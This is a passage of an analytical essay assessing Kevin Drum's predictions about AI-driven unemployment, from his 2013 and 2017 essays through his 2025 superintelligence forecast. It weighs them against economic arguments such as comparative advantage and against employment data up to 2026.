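### From computing power to human ability

Drum answered four objections in the October essay, the first two about computing power. One was that Moore's law, the doubling of computing power for a given cost about every two years, would reach physical limits. He replied that engineers could keep increasing total power in other ways. Google had just built a chip that it said ran machine-learning tasks up to 30 times faster than an Intel processor, and the world's fastest computer used about 40,000 processors with 260 cores each.

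The next objection was that people had been predicting AI for decades and it never came. Drum's answer was that the early optimists had been working with a billionth of the power of a brain. Once they realized this in the 1970s, he wrote, the field became "almost painfully realistic". (That is too kind to the field, which went through another round of inflated promises in the 1980s.)

But he admitted that the fastest computer already had about the same raw power as a human brain and wasn't remotely intelligent, so power alone clearly wasn't enough. Elsewhere in the essay, he described a chart that showed computers reaching a tenth of a brain's power around 2035 and full human-level AI a decade later. The chart presumably tracks cheaper machines than the fastest computer, but Drum doesn't say which. He also treats matching the brain's power and matching its abilities as the same event.

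Drum gave a one-sentence reason for expecting AI's abilities to follow from greater computing power. The supercomputer cost more than $100 million, but he expected the same power to cost less than $1 million in ten years, with thousands of teams testing AI software on it. He expanded on this in *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon*, published in Mother Jones in July 2018. There he called software "almost certainly the gating item" and guessed that true AI was still two or three decades off. He thought software research would "skyrocket" once tens of thousands of researchers could afford such machines, rather than just the one or two hundred with gigantic budgets.

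This argument is much better than the lake analogy. In it, cheap computing speeds up research, which could take longer than expected. It is still a guess about how quickly people will discover things, and a curve of computing power can't show whether that guess is right.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had tried to connect computing power to ability more directly in the 1990s, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the human brain in the 2020s, citing thirty years of experience in computer vision. A computer running a million instructions per second could follow a white line, one with ten times the power could follow complicated patches of grey, and one with a hundred times the power could follow a road. Drum's examples of progress, from chess to *Jeopardy!* to Go, suggest the same pattern, but he didn't match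 them to the power each required.

### Would there be new jobs?

The third objection was that machines would act intelligent without really being intelligent. Drum dismissed this as "a tedious philosophical debating point", and for his purposes it was, because an employer choosing between a person and a program cares about the work.

He spent more time on the fourth, that earlier waves of automation had always created new jobs. Looms and steam engines replaced muscle, he wrote, and people moved into jobs tending the machines. But robots as capable as people would take the new jobs too, including building and repairing other robots. They would also be cheaper than people and could work 168 hours a week.

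The economist David Autor gives the usual explanation of why automation hasn't wiped out most jobs. It replaces some labour but complements the rest, making the remaining human work more valuable. A bank that automates its form-reading still needs people for everything else, and may need more of them as it grows. Autor accepts that we can't tell from past experience what more powerful AI will do. Drum was right that if true AI could also do all the remaining work cheaply, there would be no human work left for it to complement.

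However, Drum was also predicting mass unemployment well before true AI arrived. He expected routine work to vanish by the mid-2030s and human-level AI to arrive at least a decade later. In the meantime, there would still be plenty of work that only people could do and the historical pattern could hold, so his answer is much stronger for 2060 than for 2035.

### Surowiecki's missing productivity boom

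James Surowiecki, a business journalist, argued in Wired in 2017 that if automation were transforming the American economy, productivity would be rising sharply and jobs would be getting harder to find. Neither was happening. Job churn was low, people were staying in their jobs about as long as they had for decades, and wages were rising, though slowly.

In Mother Jones' *Robots*, Drum was exasperated by two arguments against the prediction of mass unemployment, low productivity growth and the Industrial Revolution. He called them the "absolute worst" arguments and said that smart people who used them were embarrassing themselves. He argued that productivity figures couldn't show the effects of AI because AI didn't exist yet. He expected the "first glimmers" of it in about ten years and full AI 20 or 30 years after that.

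That answers Surowiecki's criticism of the forecast. But in the October essay Drum added that the share of people with jobs and the labour share had both fallen since 2000, and that this was consistent with "old-school automation". This is hard to reconcile with his agreement that output per worker had stalled. If old-school automation was displacing enough workers to move national statistics, output per worker should have been rising faster.

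In a 2013 passage that Birch quotes, Drum had proposed testing this by watching whether the five trends rebounded when the economy picked up. He said a continued slide would mean "we've already entered a new era". By 2017 the economy had picked up, and Drum accepted that jobs had become steadily more plentiful. His list of trends no longer included fewer job openings. For the others he compared the present with 2000, which can't show whether they had rebounded since 2013.

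Drum thought some objections were respectable. In a footnote to his reply to Surowiecki, he named three: Moore's law might be breaking down, robots might never be sociable enough for some jobs, and scientists might be underestimating what it takes to emulate a brain. He discussed the first at length in October, but gave social skills only a couple of lines and never really dealt with the last, which mattered most given what he had admitted about the supercomputer.

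### Who would own the robots

Drum discussed remedies only briefly in the first essay. He thought the simplest was to tax capital at high rates and use the money to support displaced workers, though he wondered whether people would be happy with "bread and circuses". He noted that the Romans had got used to it, with slaves doing the work that robots would do.

By 2017 he had a longer list of possible government responses. He expected governments to begin by stretching the existing welfare state while pretending that everybody could find a job, which he called the "bury our heads in the sand" option. A modest universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, might come next. He thought the most likely outcome was a generous version, enough to live on comfortably. Eventually governments might set it high enough to persuade people to leave their jobs to robots that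 did them better.

Drum was less keen on Gates's suggestion to tax robots as if they were workers. He thought companies would move their robots abroad unless every country adopted the tax, so he expected it to slow job losses only modestly. The economist Robert Shiller had proposed spending the revenue on wage insurance. Drum called this a basic income by another name, although wage insurance, unlike a basic income, goes only to people whose pay has fallen.

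His most radical option was for the government to own all intelligent robots, auction their services to private companies and divide the proceeds among the population. He also considered a flat 90 percent tax on all income, and high taxes on the few things that would stay scarce, such as Rembrandts and beachfront property in Southern California.

Drum expected the rich to fight redistribution and then give in, because if robots replaced all workers, factory owners would have no customers with money. This reasoning is shaky because if the government taxed owners and gave the money to people who spent it on the owners' goods, the owners as a group would be handing over goods and getting their own money back. They might do better to make things for one another. Redistribution would probably depend on voters forcing it through, which is closer to what Drum wrote about politics.

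He thought only the Democratic Party could address the problem, and that conservatives wouldn't admit it existed until they had no choice. Andrew Stuttaford objected to some of this in National Review, but he called the essay thoughtful and told people to read it with a "(very) stiff drink in hand". Drum replied in Mother Jones with *Wanted Conservative Takes on the Robot Revolution* (2017). He had called the end of work an "inexorable reality" in the essay, but now he allowed that progress might stop in 2020, before there were even driverless cars, though he "wouldn't bet the ranch on it".

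## What did he say about AI after ChatGPT, and how do his forecasts stand now?

In 2013, Drum had complained that Watson and driverless cars were the only examples of AI he could offer people. OpenAI gave him a much better one in November 2022 when it released ChatGPT, which answers questions and writes prose on request. In *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us*, posted on Jabberwocking in March 2023, Drum called it "absolutely remarkable". He thought it could already write at high-school level on almost any subject and expected college-level and then PhD-level text within a few years.

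Much of the post answered people who weren't impressed by ChatGPT. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two other researchers had just argued that such programs could describe and predict but never explain, because they couldn't work out what could and could not be the case. Other critics dismissed ChatGPT as a mere text predictor. Drum answered that if crude text prediction could produce such human-like essays, human thinking was probably cruder than people supposed. He believed it relied mostly on pattern matching and unreliable induction, in a brain that evolved for "things like gossip and hunting in groups". He also saw no reason a machine would have to think the way people do, since airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

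This was a new reason for expecting AI soon, unrelated to computing power. Drum thought human intelligence was easier to match than most people believed. That is a good answer to people who treated ChatGPT's method as proof of its limits, but it doesn't help predict when AI will arrive. Some of his readers expected progress to stall because each better model would need far more training text and developers would run out, but models have kept improving.

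### One Industrial Revolution

Drum returned to the subject of jobs that July in *Please God, no more about the Luddites*. Steven Rattner, a financier who had run President Obama's rescue of the car industry, had written that history was reassuring. Life magazine had warned sixty years earlier that automation would make jobs scarce, but employment then boomed.

Drum replied that there had been "precisely one (1) genuine Industrial Revolution", and that a single case can't tell you how the next one will go. He then gave a reason to expect a different result, which runs as follows:

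1. True AI, by definition, can do anything a human brain can do.
2. It can therefore do any new job that AI creates.
3. It will do those jobs better and more cheaply than people.
4. There will be "virtually nothing left for us".

Whether there has been only one case depends on how you count. One reader objected that Drum was treating everything from James Watt's steam engine to the internet as a single event. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that about three in five jobs in 2018 were in occupations that had emerged since 1940, so people have found new work through several waves of technology. Drum could fairly answer that machines couldn't do those new jobs, but true AI could. Another reader pointed out that if AI is unprecedented, Drum couldn't be confident about the outcome either. The sample-of-one argument weakens Rattner's case for optimism but doesn't support a prediction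 of mass unemployment, so Drum needed the argument from the definition.

Readers attacked that too. One complained that Drum was assuming mass unemployment in order to prove it. The complaint is partly fair, because a definition can't show that true AI will ever exist. Drum had addressed this in a footnote, calling disbelief in true AI "a whole different argument" and probably not one you could win. His claim is therefore only about what would happen if true AI arrived, and doesn't cover the years before then, when AI can do many jobs but not all of them.

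The third step is the weakest. Drum wrote that it also followed by definition, but his definition covers only AI's mental abilities. It leaves out what AI costs and the physical ability that a lot of work requires. A reader gave the example of a janitor, who climbs stairs and cleans rooms where the furniture gets moved from day to day. Paying somebody $35,000 a year to do that would be far cheaper than building a robot for it.

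### Comparative advantage

Even if machines were better at everything, people might keep some work through comparative advantage, the principle that it is most efficient to give each job to whoever gives up the least by doing it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce $1,000 worth of research or clean ten rooms, and a person can produce $10 worth of research or clean two rooms. Each room the machine cleans costs $100 in lost research, but each room the person cleans costs only $5, so the person should do the cleaning.

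This works only while machines are scarce. If anybody can rent another machine for $1 an hour and have it clean rooms for ten cents each, a person who cleans two rooms an hour can't charge more than twenty cents an hour. People would still have a comparative advantage in cleaning, but they couldn't live on the pay. Their wages depend on whether there are too few machines to do all the valuable work.

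Drum didn't discuss comparative advantage in the post. He could have argued that it wouldn't matter because computing would become so cheap, which would have fitted everything he had written since 2013. He would then have needed to show that robots would become cheap too.

There are two other reasons to think some work would survive. First, Econlib argues that Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week was wrong because automation doesn't end scarcity, and that people find new uses for the time it frees. Americans still worked an average of 34.2 hours a week in 2024. This shows that people's wants keep growing, but true AI could satisfy the new wants too. Second, customers sometimes want a person. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.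 This is a better objection to Drum, because even a clever machine can't supply human company. But it probably protects only some jobs, since few people care whether a person processes their insurance claim.

### Cashiers and truck drivers

Drum was more specific in *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, from about April 2024. He was responding to *False Necessity is the Mother of Dumb Invention* (Tabarrok, 2024), in which an economist complained about two new kinds of cashier, AI systems and people in the Philippines working over a video link. Tabarrok feared that the AI would win, and that talented engineers were wasting their time on replacing cheap labour because immigration laws kept the workers out.

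Drum replied that AI would be limited to low-productivity jobs only at first, and that bloggers and university professors were "in AI's gunsights too". He listed 3 million cashiers, 2 million truck drivers and 1 million grounds maintenance workers in the United States. He wrote that replacing them in volume was "still a few years away" but would make millions of people unemployable.

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that employment in retail sales had already fallen by 25 percent in a decade, probably because of better technology for online shopping. But the American labour market as a whole was strong, and one of Drum's readers asked when the first signs of the crash would arrive. Another, who worked for a large AI company, had seen automated ordering spread through restaurants without affecting how many people they employed. This reader thought automating the last tenth of a job would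 take 99 percent of the effort.

### Driverless cars by 2025

Whether truck drivers kept their jobs depended on driverless technology, which Drum had been predicting for years. In August 2023 California's regulators voted three to one to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Drum wrote that people kept asking when driverless cars would "really" be here, but they already were. He admitted that the cars couldn't yet go anywhere at any time, but he thought his "longtime prediction of 2025" for cars that could was nearly right.

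Several readers thought Drum was making the test easier. One wrote that he had "defined down success to merely getting government approval". Another found a November 2018 post in which he had also declared that driverless cars had arrived, and had moved his date up from 2025 to 2022. In that post he defined success as a car that ordinary customers could buy or lease. Readers in snowy states added that San Francisco has nearly ideal weather.

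Another reader questioned the safety record. American drivers cause about 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, and by this reader's count the two companies' cars had driven about 2 million miles without passengers' help. At the human rate, you would expect 0.027 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence of safety.

The doubts about Cruise were justified. California suspended its driverless permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Waymo did much better, and by April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. In 2025 a passenger could hire a driverless car in San Francisco or Phoenix, so Drum was right by the standard he used in 2023. But nobody could buy a car that would drive itself anywhere, which was the standard he had set in 2018, and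 by that one he was wrong.

### Superintelligence in 2033

Drum gave his last known date for AI in *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*, where he wrote, "For now I'll stick with 2033", and added that he would have to reach 74 to see it. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that the company was beginning to aim beyond human-level AI at superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. VentureBeat (2025) covered the excitement this caused in the first days of January 2025, so Drum was writing about two months before he died.

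In 2017 and 2018 Drum had put human-level AI two or three decades away, but now he expected superintelligence by 2033. He didn't explain the date, and a reader asked where he had got it. He also didn't say whether he had changed his dates for when AI would take people's jobs. He should have changed them, because by his own reasoning surgeons and novelists couldn't keep their jobs into the 2040s if superintelligence arrived in 2033.

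Drum repeated that AI at human level and above would cause "massive, permanent unemployment". He thought it would probably also set off a populist rebellion, because the rich weren't ready for a huge transfer of wealth to people without jobs. He expected everyone to accept the transfer eventually, but thought the transition would be "a shitshow" until then. This was gloomier than his 2017 view that the rich would resist and then give in.

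### Other dangers

Drum seems to have written very little about whether AI might escape human control or cause human extinction, and he doesn't seem to have taken a clear position on regulating the companies that build it. In 2023 he asked whether people could produce something better than the human brain, and answered, "I sure as hell hope so." He mentioned a ban on robot labour in his reply to Rattner, but only as one of several things that might happen.

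Drum did notice AI's everyday failings. A reader of the Altman post recalled that he had written a few days earlier that AI models were full of inaccuracies. The technology blogger Gruber (2025) recalls that in the last week of his life, Drum wrote about the Los Angeles Times's new AI-generated "bias meter".

Drum's proposals to tax the owners of robots, or have the government own them, would work only if someone could still control the robots. He assumed this without discussing it, even when he was predicting superintelligence within eight years.

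### The forecasts so far

Most of Drum's forecasts aren't due yet, and some of the ones people associate with him came from others.

| Forecast | Whose | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars that ordinary customers can buy or lease | Drum, 2018 | 2022 | Missed |
| Mass unemployment begins | Drum, July 2017 | About 2025 | Has not happened |
| 38 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation | PricewaterhouseCoopers, cited by Drum in 2017 | Early 2030s | Not yet due |
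| Superintelligence | Drum, 2025 | 2033 | Not yet due |
| Routine work disappears | Drum, October 2017 | Mid-2030s | Not yet due |
| Surgeons, novelists, construction workers and police officers replaced | Drum, October 2017 | 2040s | Not yet due |
| Nearly all normal jobs gone | Drum, October 2017 | About 2060 | Not yet due |
| Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | Survey by an Oxford and Yale team, cited by Drum in 2017 | Early 2060s | Not yet due |

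The 2025 forecast was the headline of a July 2017 Mother Jones post, "Mass Unemployment Will Start Around 2025". It was five years earlier than the date in his 2013 essay, and he would have done better to keep the original date.

### What AI can do

AI has advanced faster than Drum expected in 2017. He was right that PhD-level text was a few years away. AI models now prove new mathematical theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. By his 2017 timetable, human-level AI was still almost two decades off.

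Drum was less successful in predicting the order in which AI would learn to do different kinds of work. It learned to do a lot of highly skilled desk work while it still struggled with simple physical jobs, whereas he had expected routine work to go first and skilled professions later.

One of Drum's readers predicted this in 2024, replying to his list of cashiers, truck drivers and groundskeepers that the groundskeepers were a lot safer than "lower-tier lawyers and coders".

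### What has happened to jobs

Employment has changed much less. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026), American unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026, compared with just under 4 percent when Drum wrote about cashiers. In May the journalist Ingram reported that MIT Technology Review had concluded there was little evidence of a large AI effect on white-collar work.

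Companies do say they are cutting jobs because of AI. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports more than 150,000 layoffs in October 2025, the worst October in over two decades, and attributes about 50,000 of them to AI. But Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm that counts these announcements, gave a figure of about 31,000 for October and roughly 50,000 for the whole year to date. Even 50,000 is fewer than one in every 3,000 American jobs. MIT FutureTech also warns that it is too soon to know how far AI was to blame, since a company may prefer that explanation to admitting that business is bad.

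The recovery after 2013 has also undermined Drum's claim that automation was already eliminating jobs. He had proposed testing this by watching whether his five economic trends rebounded with the economy, and at least employment did. About 76 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs in 2013. The figure rose to 80.6 percent by January 2020 and, after the pandemic, reached 80.9 percent in June 2023, according to the policy writer Yglesias, who blames the earlier weakness on governments that settled for a slow recovery. Pethokoukis, in *The AI Revolution*, similarly thinks people in the 2010s saw high unemployment alongside smartphones and machine learning and connected the two.

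Drum's forecast for the mid-2030s will be much harder to meet. He said that routine work employed nearly half the labour force, so more than 70 million jobs would have to disappear in about nine years, or roughly 8 million a year. The country lost about 4 million a year in the recession of 2008 and 2009. Nothing in the employment figures suggests that this has begun, but if Drum's Lake Michigan analogy is right, there wouldn't be much warning.

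More people now share his worry. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Economists remain mostly sceptical. Yglesias thinks he was right to doubt the fears of the 2010s, but he now writes that it is "time to think seriously about AI-induced job displacement".
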